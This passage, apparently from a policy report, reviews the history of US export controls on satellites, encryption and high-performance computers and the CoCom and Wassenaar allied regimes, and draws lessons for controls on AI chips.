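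From the start, the monitoring requirements did not apply to launches in NATO countries and other major allies, or by companies from those countries. In April 1999 a House committee approved a bill that would give allied buyers preferential treatment in licensing. But satellites and parts sold to allies were still classified as munitions, with all the paperwork that involved.

### What the law cost the industry

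In 2001, according to Kan, the Satellite Industry Association claimed that the new controls had cost California companies $1.2 billion in potential revenue and more than 1,000 new jobs. It also said the American share of orders for large commercial satellites, those in geostationary orbit, had fallen from 76% in 1997 to 45% in 2000, with European companies taking the rest.

Those percentages represent only a few satellites. American companies won 19 orders in 1997 and 13 in 2000, so the totals were

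19 ÷ 0.76 = 25

13 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 29

American orders fell by 6 while European orders rose from 6 to about 16. This is a large shift, but the association measured it from the American industry's best year. The law also did not take effect until March 1999, so some of the fall may have happened before then. In addition, a count of orders does not show how much each satellite was worth.

The lost jobs and contracts that the industry reported had other possible explanations. Analysts expected fewer than 25 to 30 orders a year worldwide for several years, few for the number of companies competing. Supporters of State's control cited a June 2001 GAO report, which found that State and Commerce took similar amounts of time to review licences. Heritage Foundation's *Proceed With Caution in Approving Satellite Exports to China* noted that the industry had made similar claims during the sanctions of the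 first Bush administration.

The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) explains that foreign buyers also disliked having American controls still apply to a part after they had built it into their own product. This may have been a bigger problem than slow licensing. Suppose a French company builds a $100 million satellite with $2 million of American components and wants to sell it to Brazil. Under Commerce rules it would normally need no American licence, because controlled US parts make up less than 25% of the satellite's value. Under ITAR it would need one even if the only American part were a connector.

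A manufacturer could avoid this by buying nothing American. The departments found that uncertainty about licences had encouraged other countries to develop "ITAR-free" satellites, which excluded US suppliers. This hurt component makers as well as the big satellite companies, and the US government could no longer see what other countries were building.

The law also created a lot of work for little result. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licence applications to export satellite parts to 36 friendly countries. It approved 95.7% without conditions, and the government denied or returned 0.3%, about six applications.

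*Is China Gaining Ground in the New Space Race*, published by the Coalition for Prosperous America, an advocacy group, argues that ITAR worked like a tariff and kept space manufacturing in the United States. That could be true even if ITAR also hurt the industry, since rules that discourage foreign customers may also discourage American companies from moving production abroad. But Congress had not said the law was meant to protect domestic factories.

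### Why reversal took until 2013

The transfers of 1992 and 1996 had needed only a president's decision and new rules, but after 1998 a president who wanted to relax the controls on satellites had to persuade Congress. The Departments of Defense and State point out that satellites became the only dual-use items that the law required the government to treat as munitions. A president could still relax the controls on any other product once it became mainly civilian or widely available.

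Representative Sam Gejdenson introduced a bill to return satellites to Commerce as early as May 2000, and Howard Berman introduced another in 2001, with the Republican Dana Rohrabacher as co-sponsor. A House committee added Berman's text to a wider export control bill, which did not become law. Some members of Congress had an institutional reason to resist the move. Large exports under State's system have to go to Congress for review, which gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in particular a say it did not have over Commerce licences.

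In the defence act for fiscal year 2010, Congress asked Defense and State to assess the risks of changing the law. In their final report, in April 2012, the departments said that keeping ordinary commercial satellites on the Munitions List gave "no noticeable benefit to national security", because countries could buy similar technology elsewhere despite the stricter American rules. A Defense official told SpaceNews that "literally hundreds of thousands of items" could move to Commerce. The report was not neutral, because the administration was already rewriting its export lists and wanted back the power to move satellites off the Munitions List, but it came from the two departments that had opposed a full transfer in 1995. Congress returned that power to the president in the defence act for fiscal year 2013, and some commercial satellites moved to Commerce in 2014.

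None of this was meant to reopen trade with China. The departments proposed a presumption of denial for China and other countries under American arms embargoes, and an end to the 25% allowance for those destinations. Sending them a European satellite with even one specially designed American connector would still require a licence, which would probably be refused. The 1990 ban on launches by Chinese rockets remained. Even Berman's bill, eleven years earlier, had left satellites bound for China under State Department control.

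The satellite law therefore lasted in two of the three senses that matter for export controls: it stayed in force and officials applied it. It is doubtful that it lasted in the third sense, by denying China much. It probably prevented more advice of the kind Hughes and Loral had given, but it couldn't undo what Chinese engineers had already learned. By 2012 the government accepted that it could not keep space technology from countries of concern. CSET's *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies*, a study of satellites as a precedent for AI, concludes that such controls can delay a determined rival but are unlikely to stop it, and that they lose much of their effect as a technology spreads.

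### Satellites and AI chips compared

In both the 1998 and 2026 cases, sellers persuaded a president to loosen controls and then lost much of their standing in Washington. In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive stepped down and the administration tightened the rules on remote access to chips. Members of Congress have again used the yearly defence bill to press for stricter controls.

But the November tightening was a BIS rule, and controls of that kind did not last for satellites. The two satellite statutes also had different results. The 1990 ban on Chinese launches let the president make exceptions, and presidents did so about once every eight months. The 1998 law gave the president no power to move satellites back to Commerce, and they stayed where Congress had put them. If Congress writes chip controls into law but lets the president waive them in the national interest, the 1990 ban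 is probably the better guide to what will happen.

The scandal, however, had an effect separate from the statute's. Presidents could still waive the launch ban after 1998, but Kan's list, which runs to 2001, contains no waiver after the one for Chinasat-8 in February 1998. The probable reasons are new sanctions and suspicion of the industry.

Chip controls are easier to defend than the satellite controls were because American chips face less foreign competition. Several countries could build satellites comparable to American ones, and none of them controlled every commercial satellite as a munition, as the United States did, so the strict American rules sent customers to Europe. Chip production is much more concentrated, and CSET found that controls work better when production is concentrated. If foreign suppliers catch up, a chip statute could become as hard to justify as the satellite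 law was by 2012, and it could be just as hard to repeal.

China's position is different too. In the 1990s it had its own rockets and was selling launches to American companies, and the main worry was the advice those companies gave it in the process. They could also launch on other countries' rockets, and 22 of GAO's 43 campaigns used Russian ones. With AI chips the worry is the product itself, which China can't yet make in comparable numbers, and a company that can't sell to China loses the revenue. The AI chip market is also vastly larger than a market of 25 or 30 satellites a year. Chip sellers therefore have more to gain from fighting a statute than Hughes and Loral did, and more money to spend on it.

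The satellite law applied to every destination, including America's closest allies, and the best argument for changing it concerned sales to those allies. Arguments that China should be able to buy more had little success. A chip statute limited to China and a few other countries would give opponents far fewer grounds for complaint, so it might last longer. A law as broad as the AI Diffusion Rule would repeat the satellite law's mistake of covering too many countries.

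Party politics are also less favourable to a new statute than in 1998, when Congress was acting against a president of the other party. In 2026 Republicans held the White House and both chambers, so Republican members who wanted stricter controls had to confront their own president.

This single case shows that rich, well-connected companies can lose for over a decade, longer than the theory of concentrated losses would suggest, but not how often this happens. The statute and the scandal arrived together, so their effects can't be fully separated. The controls on computers are a useful check, since Congress had also used a defence bill to reverse Clinton's easing of controls on the most powerful machines.

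## Encryption and computers in the 1990s: controls that industry pressure did undo

Commercial satellites returned to the munitions rules in March 1999. Over the next six months, the Clinton administration raised the speed above which a computer needed an export licence and announced that it would lift most limits on encryption. Both decisions came soon after the Cox Report criticised computer exports to China as well as satellite launches. Commerce Department rules already covered computers and encryption, so the president could relax the controls without a new law.

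### Encryption as a munition

Encryption was for a long time mainly a way of protecting military secrets, and the State Department controlled its export under ITAR. As Nunno (2001), in *Encryption Technology*, explains, the department generally allowed exports only of products with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the time it takes to find a key by trying every possibility. In January 1997 it took 3.5 hours to break a 40-bit key. A 56-bit key has 16 more bits, so the same equipment would have needed

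3.5 hours × 2^16 ≈ 229,000 hours

or about 26 years. In January 1999 a privacy group's purpose-built machine, working with a network of nearly 100,000 PCs, did it in less than a day.

The National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to keep reading the foreign communications it intercepted. The FBI was also worried about criminals using encryption at home, where the law put no limits on it. Export controls could also weaken the encryption sold there, because most companies did not want to make one product for Americans and a weaker one for everybody else. The administration used export licences to push companies towards key recovery, in which a third party keeps a spare key that the police can obtain with legal authority.

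In December 1996 the administration moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to Commerce's rules. This transfer came only weeks after the one for satellites but gave the industry less freedom. A company could export 56-bit products without key recovery only if it was developing a key recovery system, which it had to finish within two years. Commerce granted licences for six months at a time and stopped renewing them if the work fell behind. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length.

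### The SAFE Act

Computer companies thought foreign customers would avoid any product whose key the American government could obtain. Privacy groups feared officials would read private files. In March 1998 more than 100 companies and organisations formed a lobbying coalition called Americans for Computer Privacy, whose members included Microsoft, America Online and the National Rifle Association. A year later its director testified before a House subcommittee. The House Judiciary Committee's record of that hearing, *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act* (2000), also lists witnesses from a civil-liberties group, an anti-tax group and a software company, as well as the NSA and the Justice Department.

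The hearing was about H.R. 850, the SAFE Act, which the Republican Bob Goodlatte had introduced in February 1999. It would have banned the government from requiring key recovery and let companies export any "generally available" encryption product without a licence after one 15-day review. The same exemption covered ordinary computers. Including Goodlatte, 258 of the House's 435 members sponsored the bill, among them leaders of both parties. Another sponsor was Christopher Cox, who had just led the investigation into satellite launches, so a member could favour strict controls on rocket technology and still support relaxing those on software.

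Five House committees then produced five versions of the bill. Judiciary, Commerce and International Relations kept the freer export rules, although Commerce's version would also have made it a crime to disobey a court order to decrypt data, a provision that privacy groups opposed. The Armed Services and Intelligence versions would instead have given the president more power to restrict exports. All five versions reached the Rules Committee, which controls access to the House floor, by 23 July, and went no further. An earlier version of the bill had stopped there in the previous Congress. A more cautious Senate bill, which would have allowed exports of 64-bit encryption at once and 128-bit encryption by 2002, also got no further than committee approval.

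In September 1999 the White House gave the industry most of what it wanted anyway. Under the rules that Commerce issued on 14 January 2000, companies could export retail encryption products of any key length, after a technical review, to any non-government buyer outside seven countries that Washington considered supporters of terrorism. China was not among the seven. The rules no longer required key recovery, but exporters still had to report their sales and needed a licence to sell to foreign governments.

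### Why the White House gave way

Lobbying best explains the timing. The administration reversed its policy about two months after a bill with majority support had reached the last stage before a vote. But the industry had opposed key recovery since 1993 and had failed for six years to defeat it, because the NSA and the FBI were organised too. Congress did not force the president to change the policy either. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in a full House, 32 more than the bill had sponsors, and two committees had already amended the bill to work against its supporters' aims.

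A second explanation is that software is easy to copy. Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) used 128-bit keys without key recovery, so its owner, Network Associates, couldn't export it. But the company could export a book by PGP's creator that contained the specifications. A Swiss company wrote its own version from the book, and a Dutch firm sold it under the PGP name. An older version of PGP was already on the internet. Easy copying explains why the control denied foreigners so little, but people had been copying PGP for years while the control stayed in force.

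The courts also put pressure on the controls. In May 1999 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that the First Amendment protects encryption source code as scientific expression. A judge in another case had ruled the opposite way in 1998, so the law was unsettled. The January 2000 rules exempted source code that anyone could use without paying a royalty, which probably reduced the government's risk of losing more cases.

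The third explanation is foreign availability. A George Washington University study of June 1999, which Nunno cites, found more than 800 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. Officials replied that few people used the foreign products and that some were weaker than advertised. Allied governments were a bigger problem for them, because key recovery would have needed other countries to adopt it. The OECD neither endorsed nor rejected it, and Canada, France and Germany were among those that relaxed or dropped their own rules.

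Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) argue in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* that the European Union in practice ended the old controls when it abolished restrictions on encryption trade between its members in 2000. That was too late to explain the American decision to relax controls in September 1999, but it may well explain why the United States freed exports to EU governments in July 2000.

Copying and foreign products had made the encryption control ineffective, and lobbying then made it politically difficult for the White House to keep. The computer controls help separate these causes, because people could not copy supercomputers as they could software, and foreign companies sold very few.

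### Speed limits for computers

Commerce measured a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 1 was for close allies, tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Israel, and tier 4 was for countries such as Iran, to which exports were practically impossible. The table combines figures from GAO and *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). It shows the speed above which a sale to a tier 3 country needed a licence. For the years before the tiers existed, it shows the general limit.

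| Announced | Civilian buyers | Military buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 (from early 2000) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Foreign competition can't explain this. In 1998 GAO found that American manufacturers reported losing no sales in tier 3 countries to foreign rivals. Japan, the other main producer of supercomputers, had stricter controls than the United States. When the United States raised the limit in their joint agreement to 2,000 MTOPS in 1993, Japan protested and raised its own limit only to 1,500.

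Computers assembled abroad from American parts competed with complete American machines. In 1999, according to GAO, civilian buyers in China and Russia could import processors of up to 1,900 MTOPS without a licence, along with most of the other components of a machine with four or eight processors. They could then assemble a computer that would have required a licence if imported whole. *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 study that the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned before the 1996 increase, had already warned about this. According to GAO's summary, it concluded that controlling computers below 7,000 MTOPS would cost too much and become less and less effective.

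### How fast a threshold ages

Suppose that ordinary machines run at speed S, that the threshold stays at T, and that speeds double every D months. The threshold catches ordinary machines after

D × log₂(T ÷ S) months

In October 1999 a computer with eight Intel Pentium III Xeon processors ran at about 8,983 MTOPS, and the civilian limit was 12,300:

log₂(12,300 ÷ 8,983) ≈ 0.45

Such machines would reach the limit in about 8 months if speeds double every 18 months, or in about 11 months if they double every 24. The limit would therefore be out of date between June and September 2000. GAO published a forecast by the manufacturers that an eight-processor machine would reach 12,251 MTOPS by July 2000.

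The August 2000 limit had an even smaller margin. The administration set it at 28,000 MTOPS because it expected a 26,000-MTOPS machine to be widely available early the next year. That margin equals only two or three months of progress, and the limit rose again in January 2001. To last five years, a limit would have to start at 5.7 times the speed of ordinary machines if speeds double every 24 months, or 10 times if they double every 18. But a limit that high would immediately free machines much faster than ordinary ones from control.

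But ageing explains only part of the increase. Between January 1996 and January 2002 the civilian limit rose 27-fold, while a product whose speed doubles every 18 to 24 months becomes 8 to 16 times faster in six years. Part of the difference probably arose because officials changed their idea of an ordinary computer. The 1999 limits roughly matched machines with four and eight processors. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that the 2002 limit was meant to allow exports of a popular server with 32. Officials had also relied on the industry, which wanted higher limits, for their estimates of what would soon be on the market.

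Buyers could also get round the limit by linking many slower computers into a cluster. In December 2000 GAO called the whole control system "ineffective" because people had already used readily available parts to build clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit for a single machine. Engineers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build, so it was not a perfect substitute. GAO also found MTOPS a poor measure of speed because it ignored memory and internal connections. TPP, the measure for AI chips, also ignores memory.

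### A law that required explanations

Congress tried to slow the increases. In 1997 it emerged that a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory had obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence rules, and that a Chinese military research institute had a machine made by Sun Microsystems. Section 1211 of the defence act for fiscal year 1998 then required exporters to notify Commerce before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence.

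The agencies rarely objected. From November 1997 to August 1999 the government approved the export of 4,092 such computers to tier 3 countries, including 1,924 to China. Only 141 of the 4,092 had needed a licence. One reason, according to a Defense Department study cited in *Concerns Over High Performance Computer*, a chapter of the Cox Report, is that officials assumed a buyer was legitimate if they had no information about it. The act also required checks after delivery, but Senator Fred Thompson said officials had checked only one of the 190 high-performance computers shipped to China in 1998.

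The act let the president raise the 2,000-MTOPS notice level, but he had to send Congress a report and wait six months. Congress shortened the wait to 60 days in October 2000. The report had to cover foreign availability, all significant military uses of the faster computers, and the effect of those uses on American security. The wait did not apply to the separate licence limit for civilian buyers, which rose to 12,300 MTOPS immediately in July 1999.

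The increases went ahead even though GAO found one report after another inadequate. The July 1999 report discussed the economic importance of the computer industry but did not assess the effect on security. The August 2000 report covered 22 of 172 known military uses. GAO asked again for a more thorough analysis in 2002, and its *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the latest report still didn't fully meet the law's requirements.

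Even so, the law proved hard to remove. In January 2001 Clinton said he favoured ending controls on high-performance computers but was keeping them because the 1998 act required it. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the requirements. Section 1211 survived a president's opposition, as the theory of veto players predicts. But it set only a procedure, whereas the satellite law set the outcome and so held back exports for much longer. A chip law that only requires the president to notify Congress and give reasons would probably be hard to repeal too, but would not hold back exports for long.

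### The Export Administration Act of 1999

The industry's supporters in the Senate wanted to do away with repeated increases. The main law on dual-use exports had expired in August 1994, and Clinton had kept the controls going by executive order. S. 1712, the Export Administration Act of 1999, would have replaced the expired law. The Banking Committee's bill, whose main authors were Phil Gramm and Michael Enzi, raised penalties and gave the Defense Department a say over the control list. But it also exempted products that buyers could get abroad and products that American companies sold in large enough numbers to have "mass market status".

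Under the mass-market exemption, a computer would have come off the control list once enough people were buying it, even for sales to China. The president could still have intervened on security grounds, but only after meeting certain conditions. Exporters would no longer have had to wait for each new threshold. But a product's popularity at home would have become a reason to sell it to a rival, even if the rival could get nothing like it elsewhere. Such a rule would be dangerous for AI chips, because a company might sell a chip in enormous numbers to American data centres while China had no comparable supplier.

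Thompson attacked the bill at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in April 2000, arguing that the controls cost little (*S. 1712, Export Administration Act of 1999*, 2003). He said that fewer than 1% of exports needed a licence, that officials approved about 90% of applications, and that the Congressional Research Service put the total loss at $2 billion to $4 billion a year. Slade Gorton of Washington State, who supported the bill, had told the same hearing that exporters found it extremely difficult to operate under the existing system. Thompson said that he and the chairmen of the Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Intelligence Committees all had unresolved concerns, and he wanted to postpone the bill until after the election. The bill did not become law, and in 2006 Fergusson was still discussing proposals to renew the old act in *The Export Administration Act*.

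The bill failed, but the president could raise the computer thresholds without it. By the end of 2003, computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS could be exported without a licence except to embargoed and sanctioned destinations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

### How far AI chips resemble them

Chips are much easier to control than encryption because they can't be copied like software. A single copy of PGP was enough to supply everyone who wanted it, but every AI chip that reaches China illegally has to be smuggled in. Chips also have no obvious claim to free-speech protection, and no movement of privacy groups and gun owners has formed to defend their export.

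AI models are software, like PGP, but the government can control them more easily as long as they stay on the developer's servers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Nobody could have switched off PGP, and the same is true of AI models that anyone can download.

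The computer controls are the closer comparison to controls on AI chips. They suggest that American dominance of a market is not enough to protect a control, since American companies dominated computers too. A limit on AI chips set in TPP becomes outdated just as the MTOPS limit on computers did, and each new generation of chips gives sellers a reason to ask for a higher limit.

The 1990s computer controls differed from AI chip controls in what they were trying to prevent. Many of the military tasks that worried officials then needed a more or less fixed amount of computing. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer, and by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Once ordinary computers are fast enough for a task, export controls can't prevent it. Frontier AI has no fixed requirement, because developers keep using more compute. The US government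 can therefore stop controlling old chips and still hold back a competitor, as long as it controls the new ones. In the 1990s, it kept raising the limit to match the machines just coming onto the market.

Clusters matter even more for AI, since developers train frontier models on many chips at once. In 1999, a desktop Pentium III was rated at about 1,700 MTOPS, so a 70,000-MTOPS cluster needed somewhat more than 40 processors, all of them ordinary consumer goods. A frontier AI cluster, by contrast, needs many thousands of specialised chips, which are harder to buy unnoticed.

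The sellers' incentives have also changed. In 2004 China took only about 3% of American exports of computers and components, so computer makers were fighting for a fairly small market. Nvidia and AMD have much more to gain from sales to China. But in the 1990s many of the sellers' customers supported them, because American businesses wanted to use the same systems at home and abroad. American buyers of scarce AI chips have less reason to support the sellers.

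## How Western allies kept controls in step during the Cold War

The American satellite controls sent customers to Europe because no other government had equally strict rules. During the Cold War the United States and its allies limited this problem through a committee called CoCom, whose members agreed on goods that none of them would sell to Communist countries without the others' consent. CoCom operated from 1950 to 1994, although it was not based on a treaty and could not punish members that broke its rules.

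### How CoCom worked

CoCom began work in Paris on 1 January 1950 with seven members. By 1953 it had 15, including West Germany and Japan, and it ended with 17. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) doubted that the founders had ever put their agreement in writing.

The members had domestic reasons to keep CoCom informal and secret. Publicity might have forced some of them to withdraw, either because of opposition at home or because the controls conflicted with national law. German officials told OTA that CoCom would probably collapse if parliaments had to ratify it. CoCom therefore relied on secrecy to protect its controls, unlike the 1998 satellite law, which shielded a control from lobbying by making it hard to repeal.

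CoCom had separate lists for weapons, nuclear goods and industrial goods. The industrial list covered dual-use items and caused most of the arguments. Members agreed not to sell some of these items at all, to sell others only in limited quantities, and to keep track of how buyers used the rest.

A French company that wanted to sell Poland a computer on the embargo list first had to persuade the French government, which then asked CoCom for an exception. Delegates considered such requests every week, and a single objection could block one. France could still approve the sale by claiming a national interest, but a State Department official told OTA that members had done this only about 12 times in 30 years.

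In 1977 CoCom considered 1,087 requests. It approved 836 and rejected 31, and the rest were withdrawn or still pending at year's end. The United States had objected to 30 of the 31 rejected requests. These figures probably overstate agreement among members, because governments often kept difficult cases out of CoCom and settled them privately, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

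The United States itself made 419 of the 1,087 requests, partly because American companies led the world in computers. Its allies thought this hypocritical. They also complained that American officials routinely missed CoCom's deadlines, and some suspected the officials of delaying European sales to help American competitors.

Each government enforced CoCom's rules under its own laws. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, put CoCom's permanent staff at about a dozen people and its annual budget at roughly $500,000, so it had little capacity to police exports itself. Companies did some of the policing. German and French officials told OTA that their firms watched foreign competitors for illegal sales, though for commercial rather than security reasons.

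### What held it together

American aid gave Washington a lot of influence at first. The table uses OTA's figures, with money in billions of dollars.

| Year | US aid to Western Europe | Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe | Items on CoCom's embargo list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 86 (November) |
| 1951 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 270 (November) |
| 1952 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 285 (January) |
| 1954 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 170 (August) |
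| 1955 | 2.0 | 2.5 | no figure |

The amount of aid doesn't explain the length of the list very well. Aid fell by more than half between 1949 and 1951, while the list more than tripled. In 1954 aid was back at its 1951 level, but the list was 100 items shorter. The timing of the Korean War (1950–1953) fits the changes better. The number of items only roughly measures how strict the controls were, since one item can cover many products, but the pattern suggests that allies accepted more controls when they felt more threatened.

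Aid may still have mattered as a threat. The Battle Act of 1951 required the president to cut off aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the Communist bloc, unless doing so would harm American security. No president ever cut off aid under the act. The Office of Technology Assessment could not tell whether the threat had worked or presidents had not wanted to punish allies. CoCom's exceptions gave presidents a convenient reason to continue aid.

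By 1955 Western Europe's trade with the East was worth more than American aid, yet CoCom lasted for almost another forty years. Its members did not want to arm the Soviet Union and said they would have controlled military exports anyway. Japan could also cite the list to refuse Chinese or Soviet requests for goods it preferred not to sell, and some German officials found CoCom useful because they thought the Japanese would be less careful without it. The list had also become easier to defend, staying at around 150 items in the 1970s while the United States kept a longer list of its own.

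Washington could also put pressure on allies that depended on it for supplies. In 1975 the United States and Britain objected in CoCom to a nuclear power plant that a German company planned to build in Kaliningrad. West Germany, which imported enriched uranium from the United States and feared losing it, abandoned the project the next year. The official reason was a disagreement over electricity for West Berlin, but many suspected that the real reason was the American objections.

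This kind of pressure did not work on every ally. In November 1962 the United States tried to stop its allies from selling the Soviet Union large steel pipes for an oil pipeline. It went through NATO because it knew Britain would block the embargo in CoCom. The West German government made its companies cancel contracts they had already signed, but Britain, Italy and Japan did not take part. The embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and encouraged the Soviet Union to make more of its own pipe.

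### The Siberian pipeline, 1981 to 1982

Twenty years later, the United States and its allies argued over a 3,000-mile pipeline that the Soviet Union was building from Siberia, which would triple its gas exports to Western Europe. The Reagan administration feared that the allies would become dependent on the gas and that Moscow would spend the revenue on Western technology. The allies wanted to rely less on oil from OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, and their struggling manufacturers needed the equipment orders.

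On 13 December 1981 Poland's Communist government imposed martial law. President Reagan blamed Moscow and banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union from 30 December. *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold, 1982), a briefing for Congress, reports that General Electric lost the right to export $175 million of rotors and other parts for the pipeline's compressors. The ban also covered Caterpillar's pipe-laying machines. In February 1982 Japan allowed Komatsu to go ahead with a sale of similar machines, a case of backfill.

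The gap in the embargo that worried Washington most was in France, where Alsthom-Atlantique made compressor rotors under licence from GE and could replace the ones GE could no longer ship. The CIA's *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30, 1981 Sanctions* (1982) reports that in February the State Department opposed extending the ban to foreign subsidiaries and licensees, at least for the time being, because it was still trying to persuade the allies to adopt similar measures. Reagan extended the ban to them anyway on 18 June.

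The administration relied partly on GE's technology licensing agreements. The Congressional Research Service (1982) explained that these required the European companies to follow American rules when they sold the technology or products made with it. *The Reagan Pipeline Sanctions* (2016) cites a report that some of the administration's lawyers thought the agreements were too weak a legal basis for blocking the European contracts.

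European governments ordered their companies to ignore the American ban. France used a 1959 law to requisition the services of Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texas company. The subsidiary then had to break either French law or American rules. Britain used a 1980 law protecting trading interests to order four companies to honour their Soviet contracts, and Italy and West Germany also kept to their contracts.

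After a ship carrying three compressors left France in August, the Commerce Department banned Dresser France and a French state-owned company, Creusot-Loire, from receiving any American goods, services or technology. Dresser's finance chief said the restrictions "won't affect the pipeline order at all." Within days four senior officials, including the Secretaries of State, Commerce and the Treasury, advised Reagan to soften the penalties, and he limited them to oil and gas equipment. By early October Washington had penalised 11 European companies, counting subsidiaries, but the deliveries had not stopped.

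The sanctions faced opposition in the United States too. Dresser's parent company went to court, and the US Chamber of Commerce opposed extending American controls overseas. In September the House passed a bill to end the sanctions, after adding a condition that the president certify that the Soviet Union was not using forced labour on the affected projects. This would have been very hard to prove, so the bill offered the companies little help.

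Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November, less than five months after he had extended them. In a radio address, he said that the allies had agreed to sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives, to strengthen controls on strategic goods, and to work towards common policies on export credit (Reagan Library, 1982). France announced that it "was not a party to the agreement", according to a *New York Times* report summarised by Ultimate70s (1982). In a letter to Margaret Thatcher the day before the address, Reagan stressed his "clear expectation" that the joint work would move quickly (Reagan, 1982, in *Cold War*, Thatcher archive). He had therefore exchanged the sanctions for a plan, much of which still had to be carried out.

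American and European companies both bore costs, but the Soviet Union probably suffered less than Washington had hoped. The administration expected the sanctions to delay the pipeline by up to two years. Ed Hewett, an economist at the Brookings Institution, told a Senate subcommittee that a significant delay was unlikely, because the Soviet Union could combine the available European turbines with its own.

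Riddle, an online journal about Russia, blames the failure on America's reluctance to bear the costs of sanctions itself. Reagan had lifted an earlier embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union, so he was asking European manufacturers to give up business while American farmers kept theirs. This weakened his case. But GE and Caterpillar had also lost large orders, and their losses did not persuade the Europeans to give up their own orders.

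The allies kept cooperating in CoCom even though their compliance with the pipeline sanctions collapsed. CoCom met at a high level in 1982, at Washington's request, for the first time since its founding, and the November agreement promised tighter controls on strategic goods. European governments had refused to treat the pipeline as a strategic matter, but they still accepted some strategic controls.

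### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The next major dispute was over goods that CoCom clearly controlled. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, part of the Japanese electronics group Toshiba, and Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian arms maker, began selling the Soviet Union advanced milling machines and the computerised equipment that guided them. The machines could shape quieter propellers, which made submarines harder to detect.

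CoCom's rules prohibited selling the Soviet bloc machine tools that could move along three or more axes independently. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case* explains that Toshiba and Kongsberg each obtained their government's approval by understating the equipment's capabilities. In one account, a former employee of the trading company involved revealed the sales. In another, the US Defense Department investigated after noticing that Soviet submarines had become quieter.

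After the scandal became public in 1987, Congress punished foreign companies for breaking rules that their own governments were supposed to enforce. The Senate voted that year to ban imports from the whole Toshiba group, but the final law, the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988, was narrower. It banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, and largely stopped the US government from buying from their parent companies for the same period.

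The weaknesses in Japan's controls had gone beyond one dishonest company. In a paper written nearly three years after the scandal, the Washington firm Nomos Corporation described a system that relied largely on trust between officials and exporters. The system's legal basis was also doubtful. In 1969 a Tokyo court ruled that the trade ministry, MITI, could not use CoCom's rules to stop exports to an exhibition in China, because Japanese law allowed it to restrict exports only for economic reasons. MITI kept applying the rules anyway, and exporters rarely objected.

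In 1987 Japan amended the law to let MITI restrict exports for international security reasons. It also raised the maximum prison sentence for violations from three years to five and made attempted violations a crime. The number of MITI staff working on export licences and strategic trade rose from 40 to 103 in a year, even though the government was limiting hiring elsewhere. Nearly 2,200 companies set up internal compliance programmes, and MITI had approved about 700 of these programmes by the time Nomos wrote. Norway also passed a new export control law in December 1987.

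These changes are good evidence that the two governments took enforcement more seriously, but they do not prove that fewer illegal sales took place, since nobody knows how many went undetected before or after. The companies bore most of the cost, and Japan had strong reasons to act because the United States was its main military ally and a major market for its exports.

Multinational Monitor (1987) reported that the scandal had also set back a campaign to loosen American export controls. This resembles what happened to satellite companies after the revelations of 1998, except that the companies at fault in the earlier scandal were foreign.

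### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom lost its main purpose when the Soviet bloc broke up. In June 1990 the House voted to loosen American export controls substantially while the first Bush administration was still negotiating with allies over which controls to relax. The Heritage Foundation, which wanted to keep the controls on military technology, warned that the vote would undermine the administration's position in CoCom. American negotiators would have found it hard to defend a restriction that Congress seemed about to abolish.

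CoCom closed on 31 March 1994. Its members kept many of the old restrictions under their national laws until a new body, the Wassenaar Arrangement, replaced CoCom in July 1996. Wassenaar is not aimed at any particular country, and its 42 members now include Russia, once CoCom's main target. Members still agree on common lists, but each government decides for itself whether to approve a sale. Members report some refusals to one another, but one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse.

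When the United States blocked a French sale in CoCom, the French company lost the business, but companies in other member countries were not supposed to take it. Under CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a government that refuses a sale takes the business from its own company, and companies in other member countries are free to make the sale instead. Each government therefore has less reason to refuse.

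It is hard to say whether compliance fell after 1994, because the new rules required much less. But Washington lost the veto it had used in almost every case rejected in 1977. To stop a similar sale under Wassenaar, Washington would have to persuade the seller's government, offer it something, or threaten it.

### Why allies complied

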